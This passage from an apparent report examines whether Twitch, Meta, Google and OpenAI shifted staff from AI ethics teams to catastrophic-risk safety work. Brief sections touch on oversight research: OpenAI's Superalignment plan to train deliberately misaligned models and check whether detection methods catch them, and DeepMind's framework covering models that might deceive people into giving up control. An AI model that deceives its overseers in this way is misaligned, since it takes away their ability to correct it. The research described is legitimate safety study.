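The same layoffs removed about 15% of the staff who monitored the site for abusive or illegal behaviour, according to former employees quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). Twitch was cutting about 400 of its 2,500 employees, or 16%. The layoffs removed everyone working on AI ethics but cut abuse-monitoring staff at about the company-wide rate, if the former employees' estimate is right.

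A cut of average size can still do unusual damage on a live-streaming site. A former safety worker told Duffy that Twitch cannot check a stream before viewers see it. The worker's team had begun planning for problems, partly through a Safety Advisory Council, and Duffy points out that outside contractors are less useful for that kind of work. Nieman Lab noted that Twitch later ended the council's contracts.

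Twitch declined to discuss its approach to AI with the Post and pointed to a blog post in which its chief executive blamed the layoffs on the wider economy. The blog post also said that Twitch took its responsibility to let people stream safely "incredibly seriously". Amazon did not immediately respond to Bove. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had announced in a memo to staff that Amazon would cut about 9,000 jobs, mostly in four parts of the company including Twitch. He explained that most of Amazon's businesses had added a lot of people in earlier years.

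*Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a Financial Times story reposted by Creatori di Futuro, reports that Twitch made every team working on AI products accountable for bias, according to a person familiar with the move. This resembles the embedding that Microsoft defended, but Microsoft moved many of its specialists into product teams, whereas Twitch laid its specialists off before giving product teams the responsibility.

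Financial pressure is a plausible explanation for the cuts at Twitch. Fortune (2024) reported that Twitch was about to lay off another 500 people, 35% of its staff, amid concern over its losses. The site was carrying 1.8 billion hours of live video a month, which is very expensive even with Amazon's infrastructure. Amazon's layoffs in October 2025 also included Twitch safety staff, according to Esports News UK's *Amazon Layoffs affect Twitch employees, including Trust and Safety Team*.

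### How far the comparison goes

Twitch closed its team without a change of owner or any reported political quarrel. Twitter closed its team within days of a takeover. Snap, the social media company, offers a smaller example: a former employee told the Post that its layoffs in the summer of 2022 included one of the only people working full time on fairness in machine learning, which derailed a new internal group on the subject. (Snap said it had no dedicated AI ethics team but continued to invest in safe product development.)

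Firms can therefore close ethics teams for ordinary reasons, even when no frontier-risk team is competing for the budget. When a firm with a frontier-risk team closes its ethics team, it might have done so even without the frontier-risk team.

The cuts at Twitter and Twitch don't show that cost or politics also explains the cuts at Microsoft, Meta or Google. Twitch was losing money and had few options. Microsoft could afford its huge investment in OpenAI, so its decision to do without seven ethicists is better evidence of its leaders' priorities. Firms that build or sell advanced models also wanted to get them to customers before a competitor did, a motive that Twitch largely lacked. And two companies, one of them going through a very unusual takeover, are too few to serve as a control group.

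The cuts at Twitter and Twitch may also be connected to those at other firms. Katie Paul, director of the research group Tech Transparency Project, told Duffy that Twitter's cuts "provided cover" for other companies. That could be true of Twitch, but Twitter's cuts cannot have started the trend, because Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and Microsoft shrank Ethics and Society in October, before Musk laid anyone off.

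### Musk's xAI and Amazon's stake in Anthropic

The owners of Twitter and Twitch both soon put money into advanced AI. Musk founded xAI, a developer of large models, in 2023. In September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest in Anthropic, which was already building up its frontier red team. Resources may still have moved, then, between companies with the same backer rather than within one company.

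The dates make this unlikely. Twitter fired its ethics team before xAI existed, and Twitch laid off its own six months before the Anthropic deal. Plans can come before announcements, and Bove wrote in March 2023 that Musk was reportedly recruiting people to build a rival to ChatGPT at Twitter. Musk had closed the ethics team there a few months earlier, but hiring engineers to build a product such as a chatbot is not frontier-risk work.

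The handful of salaries cut at Twitch was too small to make a difference to Amazon's investment of billions of dollars in a company that sells AI models. The 9,000 job cuts across Amazon are a more plausible source of money, since Jassy's memo tied them to an annual review in which leaders decide what to invest in. Even so, Amazon was buying a stake in the whole company, and the red team was a small part of what that company did.

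Musk's opinions strengthen the objection. He had called AI a rare case in which regulation should come before the harm, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months. Less than five months earlier, he had dismissed the people who checked Twitter's algorithms for bias. These actions would fit someone who worried about catastrophe and thought little of ethics teams, which is the attitude critics describe. But reallocation would also require people or money to have moved from Twitter's ethics team to safety work at xAI, and there is no public evidence that any did.

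## Meta: two responsibility teams dissolved and their staff dispersed

Unlike Twitter and Twitch, Meta was building its own advanced models and could have moved its ethics staff to frontier-risk work. It released its first Llama language models in February 2023, between dissolving one responsibility team and another.

Meta's Responsible Innovation team looked for the downsides of any Meta product, whether or not it used AI. The Responsible AI team worked on the company's machine-learning models, especially on bias.

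### The Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, founded Responsible Innovation in 2018, and Zvika Krieger led it until early 2022. According to Taylor, it had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* adds that some members had a background in civil rights. The group advised product teams on possible harms to society and consulted academics, privacy specialists and users. The Wall Street Journal reported, and PC Gamer repeated, that it advised Facebook Dating not to offer a filter for race. Developers of a dating service might easily miss the harm in such a filter because some users would want it.

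When Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, spokesman Eric Porterfield told CNET that the work was "more of a priority than ever, not less", according to APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. He said that Meta was putting dedicated experts into priority product areas and had more people doing such work inside product teams than two years earlier. Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its "Responsible Innovation Team"* (2022) reports that the company also thought the money would be better spent on teams devoted to particular issues. Most members would move to other teams, though Meta did not guarantee everyone a job.

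Porterfield gave no numbers, and a comparison with 2020 doesn't show what happened to the work after the team was gone. Meta also had a financial motive. It had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in July that teams would shrink. Team members without a new role had to find one while Meta was slowing its hiring, two months before it announced company-wide layoffs.

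Krieger, who had already left, also blamed the economy. He told Vanham and colleagues that teams like his must show more impact when money is short. He said Meta still had thousands of employees working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because nobody wants to use a toxic platform. If he was right, Meta kept the work that users would miss at once, while the benefit of a team like Krieger's is harder to see because it may be that a feature, such as a dating filter, was never built.

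### The Responsible AI team

The Responsible AI team dates from about 2019, though accounts differ. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of Responsible AI in 2018 to reduce the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, states that the team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40, and then shrank to an estimated 25. Benzinga produced the article partly with AI tools, so the figures are approximate, but they fit the layoffs earlier in 2023 that TechTarget reported.

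Meta had moved the team away from the model developers before the team lost those members. In the summer of 2022 the company broke up its central AI division, which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, thought had made it difficult to turn machine learning into marketable applications. Responsible AI went to Social Impact, a department that builds tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms, though the team's job was to examine Meta's own models.

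The team's task had also narrowed. One insider told Business Insider that the question had become how to "make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI division until June 2022, found the shift to compliance reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how AI recommends content on Facebook and Instagram, but some insiders thought the cards had taken too long.

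In November 2023 Meta split up what was left of the team. Most members went to the generative-AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products and that they would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company, according to *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, a Reuters report in Zee Business.

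Michael Bennett, the responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget another explanation. He said Meta might expect legal compliance to matter more than advice from in-house ethicists, because new regulation was on the way in America and Europe. This explanation would fit the team's recent history, but a company preparing for new laws would more naturally have moved the team's members to its privacy and legal staff than to its product engineers.

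### What the specialists gained and lost

The November 2023 move probably gave most of the team better access to the models. They had been grouped with the builders of charity tools and now belonged to the group developing generative AI, where they could raise a problem before a product was finished. Kashyap Kompella, head of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that ethicists and engineers could both benefit from better understanding each other's goals and methods. The benefit of the move is less obvious for those who went to infrastructure, which provides the systems for building and running AI products.

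Once dispersed, the specialists lost the ability to work across products. The system cards covered recommendation systems on both Facebook and Instagram, and neither product's staff would have had much reason to write the whole set. Meta promised that cross-company work would continue, but did not name anyone to lead it in the statement Reuters reported. The specialists also had no common manager to set an agenda or take objections to senior executives.

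In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an NPR investigation (Allyn and Bond, 2025), Krieger described the pressures on the people who remain. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy. Meta does judge product teams, which many of the ethicists had joined, on how quickly they launch.

*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* argues that a central team helps a company share lessons and set standards while a technology is new, and that business units can take over as the technology matures. The article uses this reasoning to explain the 2022 reorganization, but the same reasoning counts against the 2023 one, because Meta's generative-AI group was nine months old when it absorbed most of the Responsible AI team.

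Kompella advises his clients both to involve ethicists during development and to keep a separate layer of oversight for risk, legal matters and compliance. In 2023 Meta still had such a layer, because its privacy and integrity reviewers had to approve new features before they reached billions of users. Dispersing the ethics teams was therefore less dangerous as long as the reviewers kept that power.

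### Automated reviews from 2025

In 2025 Meta began to take that power away. According to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained, the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team now fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system responds with an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and launches. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to request a review.

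Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the system's decisions. Yet the documents show that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Most updates to an app are presumably minor, so 90% could still be a sensible share to automate. The questionnaire is the weak point, because a team that fails to notice a risk may not mention it, and then no reviewer will see it. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Microsoft uses a similar questionnaire but requires staff to report sensitive uses to human reviewers.

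Katie Harbath, the former Facebook policy director, was more favourable. She told NPR that automation could cut duplicated effort and that companies wanting both speed and quality need it, provided people check the results. Users in the European Union may notice less change because Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about EU products.

More than 100 job cuts followed in October 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. That figure may include some transfers, because CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* cites insiders who told the New York Times that Meta was dismissing or moving at least 100 people. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote in a memo that automated reviews gave more reliable results than manual ones and that Meta therefore needed fewer people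 in some areas.

Radical Compliance found this plausible, because Meta had hired and fired in bursts for years and may well have had a messy manual process to tidy up. Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, also limits how far the company can go, because it requires strict privacy controls and independent audits until 2039.

The savings probably did not go to Meta's AI researchers. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that in the same week the company laid off 600 people from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division.

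### Trust and safety staff

Meta's trust and safety staff lost jobs in the general layoffs of 2022 and 2023, which removed 21,000 people. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back* describes the effect on trust and safety work as "outsized". The known cuts are much smaller than that total:

- about 200 content moderators, 16 members of Instagram's well-being staff and more than 100 posts in trust and integrity, according to CNBC figures in AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past*
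- most of a misinformation team of about 50, in April 2023, according to India TV (2023), which says that the rest joined trust and safety teams

If these groups do not overlap, they total more than 300 people. Krieger had said in November 2022 that "thousands" of people did such work, so Meta probably kept the great majority, but some specialties nearly disappeared. The company also cancelled a tool that would have let outside fact-checkers add comments to articles. According to Shacknews' *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs*, a Meta spokesperson would not discuss the project but said the company continued to invest in protecting its users.

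Duffy discusses the cuts alongside Zuckerberg's remark that Meta had hired many people who were not engineers. A company that wants to focus on engineering again will find it easy to cut ethicists, policy staff and misinformation researchers, whatever it thinks of catastrophic risk.

By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline is misleading because the Financial Times report behind it referred to more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content, rather than staff, according to The News International's summary, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Meta had also considered cutting some teams across the company by up to 60%, but it cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped, Stan reported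 in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

Meta's moderation teams had shrunk. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Meta employee who told the Guardian in November 2026 of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said that the AI missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and a system can improve on average while getting worse at the difficult cases the employees described.

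### Catastrophic risk and where the staff went

Meta had little formal policy on catastrophic risk when it dispersed the two teams. It signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, more than 14 months after splitting up Responsible AI.

The framework outlines Meta's testing up to then (Meta, 2025). Meta had developed and published CyberSecEval, a test of whether models that write code well pose a cybersecurity risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it relied on red-teaming, which began only once a model reached a certain level in relevant skills. It had no fixed set of tests for every model, and it referred readers to its research papers for the safeguards on earlier Llama models.

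The harms the dissolved teams studied fall outside the framework by design. Meta restricted it to outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools, which rules out almost any harm AI already causes. Meta describes the framework as part of a wider governance programme that covers other risks.

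A second version followed on 7 April 2026. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* records new instructions for each level of risk:

| Level of risk | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

The new wording is softer, but it changes less in practice than it appears to, because under the first version staff also had to reduce a high risk to a moderate one. The rules became stricter in one respect, since a model now reaches the critical level if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. Meta also added loss of control as a category of risk.

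Meta applied the rules in July 2026, when it could not rule out that its Muse Spark 1.1 model, without safeguards, posed a high risk in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2026). It released the model after judging that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

No staff from the two teams are known to have moved to a frontier-risk group at Meta. Some of the Responsible AI staff who joined the generative-AI group may later have tested models for dangerous capabilities, but Meta moved them there to be near its products. Quiñonero Candela and Chloé Bakalar, another Meta ethics specialist, later took posts at frontier laboratories outside Meta. By April 2026 Meta had a specialist group, the "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", which Meta (2026) credits with its safety report on the first Muse Spark. The tests in that report also covered more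 familiar harms, such as violence and threats to child safety, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

The best evidence of reallocation at Meta concerns authority, and it comes from after 2024. In 2025 the people who reviewed ordinary products lost their automatic right to approve a launch. A year later Meta named a Director of Alignment and Risk, who can approve a frontier model or demand more safeguards, and promised the director enough staff and computing power. There is no sign that Meta made the first change for the sake of the second, and the company says that every launch still goes through a mandatory risk review. The director's independence is limited because the post reports to the chief AI officer, who can also approve models and whose division builds them.

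## Google: an ethics review team moved while DeepMind built up safety work

Google split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, and on 21 February its main AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced a new safety organization. These events were a few weeks apart, whereas Meta's first framework for catastrophic risk came more than a year after the company broke up its Responsible AI team. If any large firm moved people, money or authority from work on present harms to frontier-risk work in this period, it was most likely Google.

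### The dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell

Three years earlier, Google had fired the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. It fired Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over her paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Mitchell then used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021).

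The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google had put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, a software engineer and vice president of engineering. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described the change as an attempt to stabilize the groups. Croak was to lead what *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* describes as a new center of expertise in responsible AI.

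Neither dismissal can have made room for a frontier-risk team like those that laboratories set up from 2023, because Google was not building one. DeepMind had had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2016, but it was then much more independent of the rest of the group. Google's quarrel with Gebru, who later became a critic of arguments about existential risk, was over research on language models, which Google was developing. Twitter's leaders let their ethics team publish embarrassing findings about a photo-cropping tool that the company could easily drop, but Google had far more to lose from criticism of language models.

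### Reviewing 500 projects a year

Unlike Gebru's researchers, the Responsible Innovation team checked Google's own projects against the company's AI Principles, a set of commitments on matters such as bias, safety and privacy. Google enlarged the team in 2022 and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

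The number of reviews more than doubled the following year, and most were about turning generative-AI research into products, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Five hundred reviews a year is roughly ten a week. Reviewers looked for unfair bias, stereotypes, misinformation and products that worked badly.

One review covered software that generates photorealistic pictures of people. The reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit to small businesses that could not otherwise afford good images, and agreed that Google should offer the technology with strict testing and safety filters. Google also tested its chatbot Bard for situations in which people might mistake it for a human, and then restricted how far it could refer to itself as one.

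According to Digital Watch, most teams at Google did not have to consult the ethics review team, although its founder, Jen Gennai, urged them to do so early. Google wrote that it reviewed all generative-AI projects. Both statements could be true if generative AI was an exception to a mostly voluntary system. In that case, the team's authority was growing in 2023, at least over the products that mattered most to Google.

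### January 2024: the team splits up

Gennai left suddenly in January 2024. Sara Tangdall, another influential member of the team, left the same month, according to Chen's (2024) Blue Tech Wave Media article, *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Google moved 90% of the staff to trust and safety, part of its global affairs division, and kept the rest in Responsible Innovation, with no reported layoffs. If the team still had about 30 people, about 27 moved and three stayed.

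A Google spokesperson said the change would strengthen the company's responsible-innovation work and extend it across the company, according to Best of AI. Google did not explain who would now do the reviews, and some employees doubted that it would keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

Google's explanation has some support. In its report on 2023, the company had already described plans to spread its AI Principles work across functions and to combine AI reviews with its general system for managing business risks. Thirty people could not easily have handled another doubling of reviews. More than 20,000 employees had completed a game that tested their knowledge of the principles, and about 1,800 had taken a newer course for technical staff, so Google was already trying to teach some of the team's expertise to others.

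But trust and safety staff mainly fight abuse, and many of the harms that Responsible Innovation considered don't involve abuse. For example, a chatbot can harm a lonely user who takes it for a person, even when both the user and the chatbot behave as the developers expected. Staff who spend most of their time on spammers and fraudsters may give such harms less attention.

Losing Gennai may have mattered as much as the new reporting line. A team that gives mostly voluntary advice depends on whom its leaders know and whether product managers trust them, and Gennai had spent more than five years building the team. Google kept most of the staff, but it could not transfer Gennai's relationships to a new manager.

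### A small cut during the Gemini backlash

About a month later, Google cut jobs in trust and safety, the department that most of the team had joined. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that the company was laying off fewer than 10 of the roughly 250 people in the group. The layoffs were part of wider cuts at Google. It is not known whether any former Responsible Innovation staff were among those laid off.

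Google was also asking members of the group to be on call over the weekend to handle faulty output from Gemini, its main generative-AI tool. Gemini was under heavy criticism at the time. Users could get it to write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election, and it invented a play-by-play account of a Super Bowl that had not yet happened.

The layoffs were too small to have funded much at DeepMind or elsewhere, though they weaken Google's assurance from the month before. A company that had just promised to strengthen this work might have exempted the department from a general round of cuts. Yet the weekend shifts are a sign that Google's managers badly needed these people to work on present harms.

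### DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organization

DeepMind had announced its new organization just over a week before the layoffs became public. The organization combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers. Google would not tell TechCrunch how many people it planned to hire. Its head, Anca Dragan, came from the University of California, Berkeley, and from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. She continued to spend part of the week at Berkeley.

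By the summer of 2024 the organization had three main parts:

- AGI Safety & Alignment, which studies how people could control far more capable AI and tests current models for dangerous abilities
- Gemini Safety, which trains the current Gemini models to behave safely
- Voices of All in Alignment, which looks for ways to make models respect a variety of values and viewpoints

Only AGI Safety & Alignment is a frontier-risk team like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in roughly the first half of 2024. That summer, the team said that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on who counted as a member. That range excluded colleagues who worked on the safety of existing products.

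Together, the two growth rates amount to about 90%. If the team had 30 to 50 members in mid-2024, it started 2023 with about 16 to 26 and gained 14 to 24 people in a year and a half. These figures are rough because the team calculated its growth using one of several possible definitions. Even so, DeepMind's frontier-risk team was probably about as big as Responsible Innovation had been, and it gained fewer people than the older team lost.

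Dragan told TechCrunch that DeepMind's leaders had made the appointment partly because of Dragan's view that work on present-day concerns and work on catastrophic risks help each other, and that the technical remedies often overlap. For example, a model that can detect its own uncertainty is less likely to give bad medical advice today and should be easier to supervise when it is much more capable.

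When asked why DeepMind's AGI safety team did not concentrate on practical defenses for current models, one of its researchers replied that most such work has little bearing on the problems of AGI safety, and that concentrating on it would make progress on those problems perhaps ten times slower. The researcher still considered some practical work worth doing because it gives researchers feedback they would otherwise lack.

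The deprioritization claim is much weaker for DeepMind if Dragan is right, because staff could then move from bias work to alignment work with little loss. The researcher's view implies that the two kinds of work need different people and projects, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Both may be partly right, since the work can share a method and still need separate testing for each danger. Dragan also had reason to present the two kinds of work as one, as the new head of an organization that covered both.

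### The Frontier Safety Framework

In May 2024 DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model's abilities could contribute to severe harm. The framework provides for regular tests of whether a model is near one of these levels. If it is, Google is supposed to apply stronger security or restrict the model's use. Albergotti (2024), in *Inside Google DeepMind’s effort to understand its own creations*, observed that OpenAI's missteps on safety that month may have created an opening for rivals that advertised their own advances. Google thus had both a commercial and a scientific reason to publicize this work.

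Critics pointed out that the first version contained no firm commitments. The safety team agreed, explaining that the science was at an early stage and that good practice would change. The team had also tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and considered the results good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

Google revised the framework in February 2025. According to Semafor, the new version covered models that might deceive people into giving up control, and added guidance on security and misuse.

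### People, money and authority

Google moved two groups of responsible-AI staff in early 2024. Responsible Innovation went to trust and safety. In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind. These teams probably included successors to the groups Google had put under Croak in 2021.

The April 2024 transfer is the only known case at Google in which responsible-AI staff joined Google DeepMind, which housed the company's frontier-risk teams. Google had left responsible AI with Google Research when it merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). It reversed that decision a year later, and Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the teams should be closer to where Google built its models.

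Employees who moved to DeepMind did not necessarily join its frontier-risk team. DeepMind also builds the Gemini models, and most of the first priorities its safety organization made public concerned present harms. No member of the Responsible AI teams is publicly known to have switched from bias or fairness to catastrophic risk. AGI Safety & Alignment could have taken in only a few of them. It grew by 37% in early 2024, which is between 8 and 14 people, and some of those people must have joined before the April transfer. All of its 2023 growth came before Google moved either group.

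The skills did not match well either. In early 2025, the AGI safety team advertised for research scientists and engineers, and it gave preference to engineers in its first round of hiring. Some of the Responsible AI researchers would have qualified, but most reviewers who specialized in ethics or product policy would not have.

Google has not published a budget for any of these teams. TechCrunch noted that Google was putting money into AI safety after cutting thousands of jobs in the previous quarter, but the company gave no figure and the cuts were spread across many parts of the business. The one statement about money in Pichai's memo is that Google was investing more in AI testing in its central trust and safety team, which had taken in "other responsibility teams". If that is accurate, the ethics reviewers' new department received new spending.

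Computing power, like staff, is scarce at AI laboratories, and OpenAI had promised Superalignment a share of its supply. DeepMind's AGI safety team reported in early 2025 that none of its projects was short of computing power and that its main constraint was people. Its leader estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. The team was evidently not getting many suitable people from elsewhere in Google.

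Authority is harder to trace because both kinds of team started with little. The Frontier Safety Framework allowed a small group at DeepMind to write policy for all of Google, which builds many products on its models. Responsible Innovation had no comparable policy. But the framework did not take over Responsible Innovation's subjects, and at first it required little of Google.

In the same memo, Pichai announced standard launch requirements for products and features that use AI. A requirement is harder for a product manager to ignore than optional advice, so this change may have given work on present harms more authority than it had under Gennai. That would depend on what the requirements were and who could grant exceptions, neither of which Google explained. By 2026 Google was presenting the framework and its four-phase process for ordinary responsibility work as parts of a single approach.

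In a December 2025 interview, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI Safety and Alignment, described the difficulty frontier-risk staff face. According to Wiblin, Shah considers it harder to get safety work done amid a frontier company's competing constraints than to decide what work to do. Ethics workers at other firms had made a similar complaint. This suggests that frontier-risk staff at Google also had to argue for their work against commercial deadlines.

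Those deadlines explain Google's decisions better than competition between safety teams does. In April 2023 workers told Bloomberg that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT, as Fortune reported. Pichai began the 2024 memo by saying that the changes would simplify decisions and help Google work "better and faster". Much of the rest was about models, phones and other products.

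### The 2026 transfer to global affairs

On 5 August 2026, Google announced another reorganization of DeepMind (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory, which Demis Hassabis had led for years. Axios reported an emphasis on moving faster and said that some DeepMind employees saw the changes as further weakening a once-independent unit (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

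Three weeks later, it emerged that Google planned to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people to global affairs, the division responsible for lobbying and public policy, in early September. The Wall Street Journal obtained the internal email announcing the decision, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026).

The team tests Gemini for weapons risks, a standard frontier-risk subject. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users, a present harm of the sort that Responsible Innovation considered when it reviewed Bard. Google moved both kinds of work together, which is difficult to explain as a choice of one agenda over the other.

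Staff told their managers that the change would make the team less independent and less able to see what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES reported a related fear that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over safety across its models and products.

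Google has given a reasonable argument for each of its transfers, but the arguments do not fit together well.

| Date | Team | Destination | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralized governance |
| January 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, in global affairs | Stronger work across the company |
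| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams from Google Research | DeepMind | Being closer to the models |
| September 2026 (planned) | DeepMind's responsibility team | Global affairs | Bringing responsibility teams together |

In 2024 Pichai wanted responsibility staff near model developers, but in 2026 Google moved such staff away. Circumstances may have changed. Testers with good tools and reliable access may not need to share a department with developers, and separation can protect them from pressure to approve a model, which is why Microsoft keeps its red team outside its product groups.

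Global affairs is an odd choice for an independent team, though. Its lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would make that harder. An independent testing team would normally report to someone with no stake in the launch or the company's public image. Google may have given the team protections it has not made public, such as guaranteed access to unreleased models or the right to delay a launch, but without them the staff's worries seem well founded.

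Some members of the team asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google rejected some of those requests. If the company had wanted to shift people from responsibility work into frontier research, it could have approved them.

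## OpenAI and Anthropic: new teams for catastrophic risk and what became of them

Google moved established responsible-AI groups in the same months that DeepMind was building up its safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic were younger and much smaller, and neither had a large ethics department to break up. Any people or money their frontier-risk teams took from work on present harms came from groups that were also quite new. A December 2023 report suggests that OpenAI shifted people or money in this way.

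### OpenAI's trust and safety team

Dave Willner wrote Facebook's first systematic content policies and later built a policy team at Airbnb. He began working with OpenAI in 2021, first as a consultant and then as its first head of trust and safety, according to Stanford's *Dave Willner*. He left in July 2023 because he wanted more time with his children. OpenAI said it depended on his team to prevent misuse and abuse of its technology, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried at the time.

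In December The Information reported that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short summary of that story, the company was replacing the whole division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Two of these were frontier-risk teams, so this appears to be a clearer case of reallocation than any at Microsoft, Meta or Google.

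Superalignment had existed since July and Preparedness since October, so OpenAI did not create either team out of Willner's division in December. Most trust and safety work would naturally have gone to Safety Systems, which was responsible for making current models safe to release. Nobody is publicly known to have moved from trust and safety to Superalignment or Preparedness. The leadership also changed. Willner had spent his career writing rules against abuse, while Lilian Weng, who headed Safety Systems until 2024, was a machine-learning researcher.

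OpenAI did a fair amount of work on present harms in those years. In its October 2023 update for the British summit, it described filtering hate speech and adult content out of its training data and investigating abuse of its products after release. It had also given artists a form to keep their pictures out of the training data for future DALL-E models. DALL-E 3, released that autumn, declines requests for images in the style of a living artist. Microsoft's ethics team had proposed a very similar restriction a year earlier, shortly before Microsoft began to dismantle the team.

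The number of people who did this work in 2023 and 2024 is unknown. By February 2025 OpenAI (2025) was describing "platform safety teams" that defined its usage policies, but again it gave no numbers. The nearest figure comes from Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, who testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the teams Kolter named, which include Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, the writers of the rules for model behaviour, and groups that conduct investigations. The total therefore includes people working on present harms as well as catastrophic risk, and nobody has published separate figures.

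### Superalignment

OpenAI started its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers. The team set out to solve the problem that people will not be able to judge the work of a system much cleverer than they are.

The team's plan, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, and then to run it on a vast scale. This would take three steps:

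1. Develop a training method that works where people cannot check the answers, for example by using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems.
2. Check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by training some models to be misaligned on purpose and seeing whether the methods catch them.

OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline and staffed the team with its existing alignment researchers and people from elsewhere in the company. It also advertised for machine-learning experts, including those who had never worked on alignment. Few trust and safety staff would have had the right training for these jobs. In its announcement, OpenAI also described the team's work as an addition to existing efforts on bias, disinformation, addiction and other harms. That assurance would be weak evidence on its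 own, but the recruiting is consistent with it.

An automated researcher needs a great many chips, which is why the promise of computing power mattered so much.

### The computing pledge

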